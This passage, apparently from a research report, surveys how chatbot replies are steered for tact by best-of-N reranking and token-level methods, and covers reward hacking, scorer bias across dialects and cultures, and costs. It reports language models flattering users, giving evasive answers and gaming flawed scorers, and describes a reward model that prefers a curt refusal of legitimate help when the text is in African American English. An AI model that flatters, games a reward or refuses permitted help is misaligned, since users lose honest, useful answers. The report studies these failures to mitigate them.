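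An evasive reply about the fourteen-minute speech might be "A speech is such a personal thing, and only you can know what feels right." It hurts nobody, but the speech stays too long. Suppose 10% of the base model's replies are like this, and a scorer for gentleness always ranks them first. Best-of-4 would then send an evasive reply 34% of the time, and best-of-16 would make evasion the usual answer, at 81%.

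### When the scorer prefers flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran best-of-N with a scorer that a company had used in practice, the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2. For each prompt they sampled 32 replies from an earlier Claude model and let the scorer choose from pools of 1 to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

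- Biased feedback: comments on an argument become warmer when the user claims to like it and cooler when the user claims to dislike it.
- Biased answers: the accuracy of a factual answer changes when the user suggests an answer.
- Mimicry: an analysis of a poem repeats the user's mistake about who wrote it.

Choosing from larger pools of candidates reduced biased answers and mimicry, but Sharma and colleagues report no improvement in biased feedback, the closest of the three to the wedding speech.

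They also added an opening exchange to each conversation the preference model read, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the same model consistently chose less sycophantic replies. An operator may therefore be able to improve a scorer just by adding the norm to its input.

A second experiment separates failures caused by the scorer from those caused by a lack of good candidates. Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with users' false beliefs, sampled 4,096 replies to each belief and used a scorer to choose the best. For the beliefs hardest to recognise as false, an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies higher still selected a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because the pool contained nothing better. With the Claude 2 scorer, the figure was about 75%. The scorer's preferences therefore caused about two thirds of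 the failures, although a model told to agree with false beliefs is an extreme case.

The scorer's choice also depended on how the truthful reply was written. A persuasive sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare correction for 95% of the false beliefs. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest beliefs it scored higher 45% of the time. If the same holds for feedback, "No. It's far too long" would probably score lower than well-written flattery, while criticism with a reason and a suggested cut would have a better chance of being chosen. The same may not hold, because those tests concerned facts and the quality of a speech is partly a matter of taste.

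#### Preferences in the training data

Cheng and colleagues found a face-saving bias in preference datasets that concerned tone more than substance. Across 1,404 requests for personal advice, the preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. But they were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions, or to suggest coping with the situation instead of changing it.

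A scorer trained on these choices would probably learn to reward a gentle tone but not a willingness to question the request. Suppose the person with the fourteen-minute speech asks how to stretch it to twenty. The most useful reply would question whether the speech should be longer, but the scorer might pick the warmest list of ideas for extra material.

But agreement isn't always flattery, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore first judged whether each user's claim was valid. They then measured how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The table shows this difference in percentage points. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices, Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices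 by annotators in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

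The overall preference for agreement was weak, and some of it was appropriate because the claim was valid. This is evidence against the idea that people generally reward flattery. But in the table, Chatbot Arena favoured agreement most on invalid claims about morals or relationships, where agreeing was wrong. Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable reply on the same kind of claim. The choice of dataset could therefore determine whether a scorer favours replies that side with someone who has treated a friend badly.

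A language model used as a judge can have the same bias without any preference data, because its instructions may lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model to score well on them. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The effect was small even though they had deliberately picked values likely to cause it, and with randomly chosen values it went in both directions. This was a training experiment, but a reranker could use the same instructions to choose among replies, so telling it to reward empathy is risky when it is judging tact.

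#### Asking for bluntness

An operator could also ask the base model for franker replies, which would change the pool of candidates instead of the scorer. Cheng and colleagues tried this on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They got the best results by asking for "direct advice, even if critical". The table compares the models' verdicts with the forum's.

| Model | At fault but cleared, before | At fault but cleared, after | Not at fault but blamed, before | Not at fault but blamed, after |
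|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 41% | 5% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 8% | 38% | 77% |

Llama 4 Scout, which had cleared nearly everyone who was at fault, stopped doing so but then blamed most of the people who weren't. None of the six methods that Cheng and colleagues tried improved on the unmodified Claude or Gemini model. On open requests for advice, prompts reduced all the face-saving behaviours they measured in GPT-4o, but its challenges to users' assumptions then tended to be superficial. Tone was easier to correct than judgment, so prompting for bluntness may produce harsher candidate replies without producing a more perceptive one.

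### When more candidates make the choice worse

If a scorer sometimes overrates bad replies, sampling more can raise the scores while making the replies worse. This is reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues define it for methods with an adjustable strength $\theta$, such as N in best-of-N, where a higher setting increases both the average score and the KL divergence from the base model. If $r_t$ is a reply's true quality and $\pi_\theta$ is the distribution of replies at strength $\theta$, reward hacking occurs when there is a threshold $\theta^\dagger$ such that

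$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta^\dagger}}[r_t] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_t] \quad \text{for every } \theta > \theta^\dagger$$

The highest-scoring reply is often one that the scorer has overrated. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's replies about the wedding speech are blunt, 35% are tactful and 5% are subtle flattery, such as "It's long, but every minute earns its place." The scorer correctly ranks tactful replies above blunt ones but mistakenly ranks subtle flattery highest. Best-of-N then sends a tactful reply with probability $0.95^N - 0.6^N$.

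| N | Tactful | Subtle flattery | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 54.2% | 9.8% | 36.0% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 44.0% | 56.0% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 92.3% | 0.0% |

As the number of candidates (N) increases, the average score of the chosen replies keeps rising, but the share that are tactful peaks at N = 5. The scorer scores only one reply in twenty incorrectly, but with 50 candidates, one of those replies almost always gets the highest score.

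Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. Reward hacking is therefore not certain, because quality can keep rising if the scorer is good. With a bad scorer, it can fall from the start. In experiments, they trained very small scorers on the preferences of a larger reward model, which they used as the measure of true quality. With some of these scorers, quality rose and then fell, as in the wedding example.

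#### How fast the errors grow

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much quality the scorer's errors can cost. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical size of the scorer's error on the base model's ordinary replies, measured as a root mean square. Let $C$ measure how much more likely good replies would have to become to match some better model. For a large enough N, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of that better model by at most about

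$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good reply. The second term grows because best-of-N can make a reply up to N times as likely as it was under the base model. If the scorer's errors are concentrated in the replies that best-of-N makes more likely, the average squared error can grow by a factor of N, and the typical error by $\sqrt{N}$. Going from 4 samples to 100 can thus multiply the typical error by 5. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss actually grows this way.

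Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N's loss can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's error, while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$. If the scorer's error fell by a factor of 1,000, best-of-N's guaranteed loss would fall only by a factor of 100.

Sriraman and Block answer that this weakness results from measuring average quality. They instead use win rates and measure the scorer's error by how many pairs it ranks in the wrong order, and they prove that a well-chosen N is then optimal apart from a logarithmic factor. They agree that too large an N still causes reward hacking, because their bound on the loss includes a term that grows with N.

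The two results are compatible because they use different measures. Sriraman and Block argue that a numerical "true quality" may not exist when people only compare replies in pairs. This objection is fair for tact, which has no natural unit. But a win rate counts a slightly clumsy reply and a humiliating one as the same loss. An operator who mainly wants to avoid rare, serious insults needs a measure that reflects how bad a reply is, such as average quality.

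### Remedies for reward hacking

The simplest remedy is to stop adding candidates before quality begins to fall. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates where quality stops rising, using one set of replies with both ordinary scores and a better measure of quality, such as ratings from a stronger judge. In the wedding example, it would give N = 5. The result depends on the better judge being right about tact, and people may disagree about that too.

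Sriraman and Block suggest picking at random from the top fraction of the sampled replies instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If the chatbot picks from the top fifth in the wedding example, it sends a tactful reply about 75% of the time and subtle flattery about 25%. These shares stay almost the same however many replies it samples, whereas best-of-50 sends flattery 92% of the time. The operator still has to choose a suitable fraction.

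Huang and colleagues propose a method they call inference-time pessimism, which gives high scores less influence. It aims for the distribution

$$\pi(y) = p(y)\,\max\left(0, \frac{r(y) - c}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the base model's probability of the reply, $r(y)$ is its score, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the method is. The program calculates the cutoff $c$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. A reply that scores below the cutoff is never chosen, and above it the weight rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially. For four equally likely replies with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the cutoff is about 0.67 and the probabilities are 58%, 33%, 8% and 0%. Raising $\beta$ makes the probabilities more even.

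They compared this method with best-of-N on school arithmetic, using 8,192 samples per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unsteered model.

| Scorer | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
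| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the smallest scorer, best-of-N made the answers worse than no selection, and pessimism prevented the loss. With the two largest scorers, the methods did about equally well. Improving the scorer helped far more than choosing more cautiously. The comparison used a very large N for best-of-N but the best value of $\beta$ for pessimism, and Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better than the pessimistic method in these experiments. The experiments scored answers as right or wrong, so they don't show how either method would handle tact.

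Two papers change the scores themselves. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) detects replies that are unfamiliar to the scorer and lowers their estimated rewards. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine several reward models and calibrate the weight of each. They report that this made selection more robust without weakening its benefits.

Neither testing for unfamiliar text nor combining scorers is certain to stop flattery. Flattering replies are common, so a test for unfamiliar text may not catch them. Combining scorers works best when they make different mistakes, but scorers trained on similar human choices may all overrate the same warm, evasive answer. If a scorer always ranks flattery above tact, no way of choosing by its scores will reliably select tact. In experiments, Khalaf and colleagues found that when a scorer's ratings always conflicted with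 true quality, the best option was to leave the base model unchanged.

### Do token-level methods share these failures?

A token-level method that uses the same scorer has the same bias, whether toward flattery or evasion. In *DeAL*, for example, using lookahead to favor harmless replies made replies to ordinary requests less helpful.

Reward hacking also affects the exponentially tilted distribution that both approaches target. The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues covers this type of distribution as well as best-of-N. Huang and colleagues add that no setting of the tilt's strength, $\lambda$, guarantees the lowest possible loss. In the last wedding example, suppose blunt replies score 0, tactful ones 1 and subtle flattery 2. As $\lambda$ rises, the share of tactful replies in this distribution grows from 35% to a peak of about 50% near $\lambda = 1.2$, then falls to 11% at $\lambda = 4$.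 A token-level method with a perfect value function would reproduce this decline exactly.

Reranking can also reproduce the tilted distribution's mistakes. Khalaf and colleagues describe Best-of-Poisson, which generates a random number of candidate replies for each prompt and sends the highest-scoring one. When scores are evenly spread, its output distribution is very close to the tilted one, so it makes nearly the same mistakes.

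When a scorer overrates a rare reply, token bonuses can raise that reply's probability much more than best-of-N can. Best-of-N multiplies a reply's probability by at most N, but an exponential bonus can multiply it by as much as $e^{\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With $\lambda = 4$ and $d = 2$, that limit is almost 3,000.

Changing word probabilities can also help when the pool has no suitable reply. In the tutoring study, a token bonus could have made "I think" more likely even where none of the 50 candidates contained a hedge. But adding that phrase to "What do you think we should do, what's the next step" would not have given the student the hint they needed.

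## Can a scorer tell what is appropriate in a particular group, dialect or culture?

Both approaches depend on a scorer, and the scorer's standard of good manners comes from particular people. If the reader's group has different manners, the scorer can apply that standard correctly and still favour the wrong reply.

### Customs that nobody states

In June 2026, Winiarek and colleagues published LoSoNA, a test of whether models can pick up a group's habits from its conversation. Each of the 38 scenarios is an invented group chat of 20 to 34 messages. In two or three of the messages, members follow a custom that nobody mentions. The last message calls for a reply, which the model has to write as a member of the group.

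Some of the customs contradict one another. When someone shares bad news, one group expects the reply to point out a positive side, another expects sarcastic enthusiasm, and a third expects a practical question and no sympathy. Some other groups never apologise for an obvious mistake, and some answer yes/no questions with only "yes" or "no".

Eight models answered each scenario under four prompts. The ordinary prompt asked only for the next message. The second told the model to reply only to the latest message, and the third also asked it to note the group's tone and habits. The fourth said there might be a repeated local pattern or norm, without identifying it. Each model wrote three replies per scenario under each prompt and passed if a judge accepted at least two. The table gives the percentage of scenarios passed.

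| Model | Ordinary prompt | Latest message only | Tone and habits | Told a norm may apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 84.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 26.3 |
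| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| Average | 33.2 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 46.1 |

Telling the models that a norm might apply raised the average score by 13 points, but Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for most of the rise. The average of the other six rose only from 30.3% to 33.8%, and Mistral Medium 3.1's score fell by 10.5 points. During development, Winiarek and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the response. Scores came close to the maximum, so the models seem to struggle mainly with noticing that the earlier messages should govern the reply.

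The set is so small that one scenario is worth 2.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval around a typical score is about 30 points wide. Gemini's results need extra caution because Winiarek and colleagues used a Gemini model to screen the scenarios. They dropped any scenario in which that model gave an acceptable reply without having seen the custom in action, which may have lowered Gemini's starting score and left it more room to improve. A Gemini model also judged the replies, although the general pattern was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 rescored them.

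LoSoNA tested prompts, not logit manipulation or reranking, so it is an inference that a scorer for general politeness would often pick the wrong reply in these scenarios. The inference is fairly safe because the screening removed most cases in which a chatbot's usual manners would have been right. Suppose a friend writes that they failed an exam, and the candidate replies are "At least you know what to revise now" and "When's the resit?" A scorer that reads only the message and the reply must rank these two the same way in every group, so it will be wrong either in the group where replies must point out a bright side or in the group that forbids reassurance.

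### Dialect

A scorer can also misjudge a reply because of the dialect of the conversation. Most of the research is on African American English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation. For example, a speaker may leave out "is" where mainstream American English requires it.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. They used PPLM and GeDi, which both steer each token, fine-tuning on non-toxic text, and a filter that generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. The prompts were the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in African American English and 50 in mainstream English. Crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from unsteered GPT-2.

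All four methods reduced toxicity but produced worse text after prompts in African American English than after prompts in mainstream English. The largest loss was in staying on topic. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less on topic than unsteered text, and they preferred GeDi on this measure only half as often after African American English prompts as after mainstream ones.

Xu and colleagues also measured perplexity, or how poorly each model predicted existing tweets. Unsteered GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African American English as on mainstream English. At GeDi's strongest setting, the ratio was almost 400. PPLM roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in mainstream English but multiplied it by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The filter doesn't change the model's probabilities, so it has no effect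 on perplexity.

GeDi, a logit method, did the clearest damage. But the quality of filtered text also fell more after prompts in African American English, so the result doesn't show that token-level steering is always worse than filtering. The filter used the same toxicity classifier as PPLM, and Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the data used to train such classifiers, because annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often label harmless examples toxic. A filter like the one that did well in Welbl and colleagues' comparison could therefore discard a good reply because of its dialect.

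Reward models have a related bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software rules to convert 1,843 pairs of good and bad replies, along with their prompts, into African American English. All 17 reward models they tested became less accurate at picking the better reply. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and 12 of the models had a statistically significant drop.

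In one of their examples, someone asks where they can have a sick dog put down. In mainstream English, a reward model gave the higher score to the reply that offered emotional support and suggested talking to a vet. When both replies were in African American English, it scored "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" higher. Best-of-N with this scorer would have chosen the curt refusal in the second case.

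When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models scored replies in mainstream English higher than the same replies in the dialect. A reranker that used one of these models would tend to choose a mainstream English reply even when the candidates included a good one in the dialect.

The evidence is weaker for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, nine of the reward models favoured African American English, six favoured mainstream English and two favoured neither. These texts were mostly tweets, which Mire and colleagues scored without a prompt, so the test was unlike a conversation. In the software translations, some reward models may have penalised awkward text, since speakers of the dialect gave one set of the translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

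*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a newer study, suggests that the bias can favor either dialect, depending on the task. Yang kept the answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Reward models tended to give slightly higher scores to the mainstream version of programming problems but to the African American English version of logic and planning problems. When Yang scored tokens individually, those found only in dialect texts scored higher than those found only in mainstream texts. A developer who checked a scorer one word at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears only in whole texts.

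A judge may also score candidates differently when it sees them side by side rather than one at a time. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three language models to rate tweets for traits such as politeness, rudeness and intelligence. Each tweet had a version in both dialects with the same intended meaning. The models rated the African American English version less favourably when they saw it alone, and the gap usually grew when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. Some other Llama models did not show the increase consistently.

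These were ratings of tweets, not chatbot replies. If the pattern carries over, a reranker would be fairer with a judge that scores each candidate separately instead of comparing them in one prompt, but some bias would remain.

### Countries and cultures

Language models also have a default culture. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared the values of eight models with those of six countries and found that the models matched the United States most closely. Naming the country in the prompt brought seven of the eight models closer to the countries' values overall. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly default to an English-speaking culture when the prompt names none. They do contain information about other cultures. A simple classifier could identify which of 22 countries a statement was about from the internal activity of Gemma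 2 9B, with an F1 score of 53% compared with 4.5% by chance.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) used activation steering during generation to move models toward countries' average answers in the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. The models' values moved, but steering one value dimension consistently shifted another.

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, change the model's scores for possible answers instead. Their method, DISCA, uses the same survey to write four personas for each country: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and one for the country as a whole. DISCA runs the model on a question once with each persona and once without any. For a choice between two options, it records the gap between their logits in each run,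 then moves the gap from the run without a persona toward the personas' average.

How far to move depends on how much the personas disagree. Suppose the correct shift is $\Delta_h$, and each of $N$ personas suggests that shift plus an independent error with variance $\tau^2$. If the program applies a fraction $\gamma$ of the average suggestion, its expected squared error is

$$(1-\gamma)^2 \Delta_h^2 + \gamma^2\, \frac{\tau^2}{N}$$

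The first term is the cost of moving too little, and the second is the cost of following the personas' errors. The total is smallest at

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\Delta_h^2}{\Delta_h^2 + \tau^2/N}$$

With four personas and a correct shift of 1, the best fraction is 80% if the variance is 1 and 50% if it is 4. Nobody knows the correct shift in advance, so DISCA can only imitate this rule. It searches for a small refinement of the average and keeps less of that refinement when two runs of the search disagree. It also pulls each answer toward a running average of its earlier answers for the same country. The independence assumption is doubtful, because all four personas come from one model and may share its misconceptions about the country.

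The main test used dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. Across 20 countries, DISCA moved all seven models closer to people's answers, by 10% to 24% for six of them and 3% for the smallest. Most of the improvement came from the personas and the running average, and removing the refinement slightly improved the results.

It is less clear that the method relies on knowledge of the country. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave it another country's personas, the error on one model, initially about 0.36, rose by at most 0.003, and the error on a larger model rose by about 0.02. Less extreme answers also score better on their measure, so the score can improve without any local knowledge.

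On NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, DISCA raised accuracy only slightly, from 55.4% to 57.6% on one model and from 53.0% to 55.4% on another. When the prompt stated the relevant rule, the unsteered model did better than DISCA.

For longer text, the method becomes a reranker. The model writes five passages, and the program chooses one using the probabilities the model gives them under each persona. Across 288 prompts that didn't name the country, this raised the number of references to things typical of it from 8 to 47. A passage can mention local dishes and still be rude, so the count is weak evidence about manners.

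#### Do reward models recognise local customs?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested whether scorers could pick the one culturally correct reply out of four, using 8,576 prompts about ten cultures. The best scorer, a large Qwen model, averaged 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Questions about values were the hardest. Scorers that did well on this test also tended to choose better replies from 16 candidates in other cultural tests, which makes the test relevant to reranking.

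Zhang and colleagues took correct replies and changed either the cultural content or only the surface wording, for example by rephrasing a sentence or removing the name of the culture. The best scorers' ratings changed mainly in response to the content, while the weaker scorers' ratings changed mainly in response to the wording. A weak scorer might therefore rate a reply that says "in Japan" above one that follows a Japanese custom without mentioning Japan.

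As a remedy, they trained a scorer to write down local criteria before judging. On Arabic, Chinese and Japanese items, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 62.6% to 78.8%. An existing training method reached 75.5% with a comparable set-up, so the training data probably explain most of the gain.

Asking people which reply they prefer doesn't guarantee local variety either. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected the morals that people drew from stories in 14 combinations of language and culture. Human raters preferred the morals written by models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, but these varied much less across cultures than people's own. A scorer trained on such preferences could reward widely acceptable replies while the replies as a whole became more alike.

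### When someone breaks a norm and repairs it

Manners also include what people do after a mistake. Hong, Choi and Kim (2025), in *NormGenesis*, created 10,800 conversations in English, Chinese and Korean, a third of which show someone breaking a norm and then making amends. More than 85% of these repairs took several steps. The most common order differed by language:

- English: explanation, apology, compensation
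- Chinese: apology, explanation, compensation
- Korean: empathy, apology, explanation

Each of these orders appeared in only about a third of the repairs in its language, and GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, so they are weak evidence of how people apologise. But they illustrate a problem with scoring replies one at a time. Suppose a chatbot has said that a wedding speech will bore the guests, and the user answers, "That was harsh." A good next reply might only acknowledge the hurt and leave the suggested cut until the user is ready for it. A scorer that rates single replies gives no credit for what a later turn could add, so it may rate this reply as unhelpful and score a message that combines an apology, an explanation and six edits higher.

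Giving the scorer the whole conversation doesn't fully solve this. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o and native speakers rate how well conversations followed social norms, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Language and rater | Norm followed throughout | Norm broken, then repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Korean, GPT-4o | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Korean, native speakers | 4.50 | 4.38 |
| Chinese, GPT-4o | 4.98 | 3.53 |
| Chinese, native speakers | 4.75 | 4.50 |

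Native speakers rated the repaired conversations almost as highly as the faultless ones, while GPT-4o scored the repaired ones about a point or more lower. Its scores seem to reflect the original offence even after the speaker had made amends. The human averages are all multiples of 0.125, which suggests they are based on very few ratings. If the difference is real, a judge like GPT-4o could score a good apology too low because of the original mistake.

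### Scorers that communities can swap

Because groups' customs conflict, a scorer that applies the same standard to every group cannot suit them all. An operator could instead keep the base model and let each community supply its own scorer. This is easiest with reranking, where a language model can act as judge and its instructions can state the local norm. A value function is harder to replace because it has learned to predict one scorer's ratings, and DExperts would need a new pair of models trained on the community's examples.

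LoSoNA's judge shows how well a scorer can work when it is given a written norm. Unlike the models it was judging, it received a statement of the custom, with an example of a reply that followed it and one that broke it. In an audit of 100 replies, a human agreed with the judge on 85. The judge accepted 29 replies, 26 of which the human also accepted, and rejected 12 that the human accepted. For reranking, wrongly rejecting some good replies does little harm as long as the judge accepts another good one.

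A better scorer helps only if at least one of the candidate replies is acceptable. The rates that Winiarek and colleagues report imply that, with the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable reply among its three in only 14 of the 38 scenarios, so even a perfect scorer would have succeeded in just 37% of them. For Claude Fable 5, the limit is 22 scenarios, or 58%, well below the 81.6% it reached when told in the prompt that a norm might apply. Sampling more replies would raise these limits, but perhaps not by much for GPT-5.5, whose three replies all received the same verdict in 34 scenarios. A community's norm may therefore have to be included in the model's prompt as well as the scorer's.

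Someone also has to decide who speaks for the community. A national average can hide minority views. In about half of the dilemmas that Dao-Sy and colleagues checked, at least one of a country's four personas lost out by the program's own measure. They say a system should never infer a person's values from their nationality and should use the person's stated preferences where it can.

Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role if it used that dialect rather than mainstream English. An operator who switches scorers automatically based on how someone writes could therefore offend the people the switch is meant to serve. Letting users choose the scorer avoids having to guess their preference.

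Some local norms are also harmful. Winiarek and colleagues warn that a model good at fitting in could copy a group's bad behaviour when the group rewards it. An operator could let communities set the norms for tone and tact but keep absolute bans, such as those on slurs or threats, in a separate filter that no community can change. That filter would need its own check for dialect bias, since Xu and colleagues found such bias in toxicity classifiers.

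## What does each approach cost, and when does it add to a good prompt?

A word list adds almost no computation to generating a reply, while best-of-N takes about N times as much. Whether best-of-N is worth the extra computation depends largely on how often the model's first reply to a good prompt is already suitable.

### Counting tokens and scorer calls

A token-level method generates a reply of T tokens once, but most versions run at least one extra model at every token. DExperts runs two, and Mudgal and colleagues call their value function once per token. Best-of-N generates N complete replies, or NT tokens, and scores each reply once. Blockwise selection generates K short continuations for every block of M tokens, for a total of KT tokens and KT/M calls to the scorer.

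The table works this out for a 200-token reply, with 16 candidates for best-of-N and blocks of 20 tokens.

| Method | Tokens written by the base model | Calls to a scorer or extra model | Tokens written per candidate before any text can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| Word list | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| Value function | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 200 | 400 | 1 |
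| Blockwise, K = 4 | 800 | 40 | 20 |
| Blockwise, K = 16 | 3,200 | 160 | 20 |
| Best-of-16 | 3,200 | 16 | 200 |

The calls differ in how much computation they take. If the program stores its earlier work, a value function processes only the newest token each time, so its 200 calls cover about as much text as one reading of a finished reply. The 16 calls in best-of-16 cover 3,200 tokens. An expert and anti-expert that are each a tenth of the base model's size together add about 20% to the computation. FUDGE takes more computation than the figure in the value-function row, because it rates 200 possible next tokens at each step, or 40,000 over the whole reply.

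GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). At that price, one 200-token reply costs 0.2 cents and sixteen cost 3.2 cents, not counting the input or the scorer. If the model also writes 800 tokens of hidden reasoning before each reply, one reply costs 1 cent and best-of-16 costs 16 cents.

The smaller GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50 per million output tokens, so sixteen of its replies cost less than one from Sol. An operator who can afford best-of-16 on a small model could often use a single reply from a better model instead, so the two are worth comparing.

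Extra candidates also bring diminishing returns, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four replies scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above a typical one, the best of 16 scores 1.77 above, and the best of 64 scores 2.34 above.

A program can save money by abandoning weak candidates early. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one such method, Speculative Rejection. If a program dropped half of the 16 candidates after 50 tokens, it would write 2,000 tokens instead of 3,200. But it would have to judge unfinished replies, so it might drop one that opens with criticism and gives praise later.

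### How long the user waits

Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing each word as the model produces it. This works with token-level methods but not with best-of-N, because any of the candidates might still turn out to be the best.

A server can generate the 16 candidates in parallel, so the user waits only for the longest one. At 100 tokens a second, a 200-token reply takes two seconds, which few people would mind. If the user asks for a six-minute version of the wedding speech, about 1,000 tokens, the screen stays empty for ten seconds. Mudgal and colleagues consider such a wait unacceptable for long texts such as essays. Blockwise selection with 20-token blocks could show the first words after about 0.2 seconds, plus the time for scoring.

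The difference matters less for models that reason before they answer, since the user is already waiting. Streaming also has a drawback for tact, because the system can't withdraw "It's wonderful!" once the user has read it.

### What commercial interfaces allow

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt another company's model for its in-car assistant. The manufacturer can't change the model, but it can use reranking, which only requires requesting several replies and choosing one.

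Logit manipulation needs access to token scores while the model is writing, and commercial interfaces offer little such access. The token bias in OpenAI's interface stays the same for the whole request, so it can apply a word list but not a classifier or a value function. The interface returns token probabilities with the text, too late to change what the model wrote. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the same interface can return up to 128 candidate replies to one request, and OpenAI charges for all of them.

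Recent models restrict access further. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, supports neither token probabilities nor a custom temperature. The fixed temperature also affects reranking, because an operator who wants more varied candidates has to vary the prompt instead. Anthropic's *MessageCreateParams*, a reference page for its Ruby toolkit, lists no setting for token biases or token probabilities. Models released after Claude Opus 4.6 also reject two older settings that limited which tokens the model could pick.

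An operator who wants the full range of token-level methods therefore has to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The operator may be able to keep the same scorer when changing models. Mudgal and colleagues trained a value function with a small PaLM 2 model and used it, without retraining, to choose blocks for two larger ones. With those models, it did about as well as best-of-N.

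### Guidance in diffusion language models

The most detailed recent cost comparison is for diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several passes, not necessarily from left to right. To guide such a model, a program provisionally completes the text, scores it with a reward model and uses the score's gradient to adjust the logits at the blank positions. This is slow because the program repeats it after filling in each token.

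Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, measured the cost on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Every method wrote four texts per prompt, and the highest reward counted, so the guided versions combined guidance with best-of-4. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on one of three benchmarks:

| Method | Highest reward | Seconds per text | Separate judge (1 to 5) |
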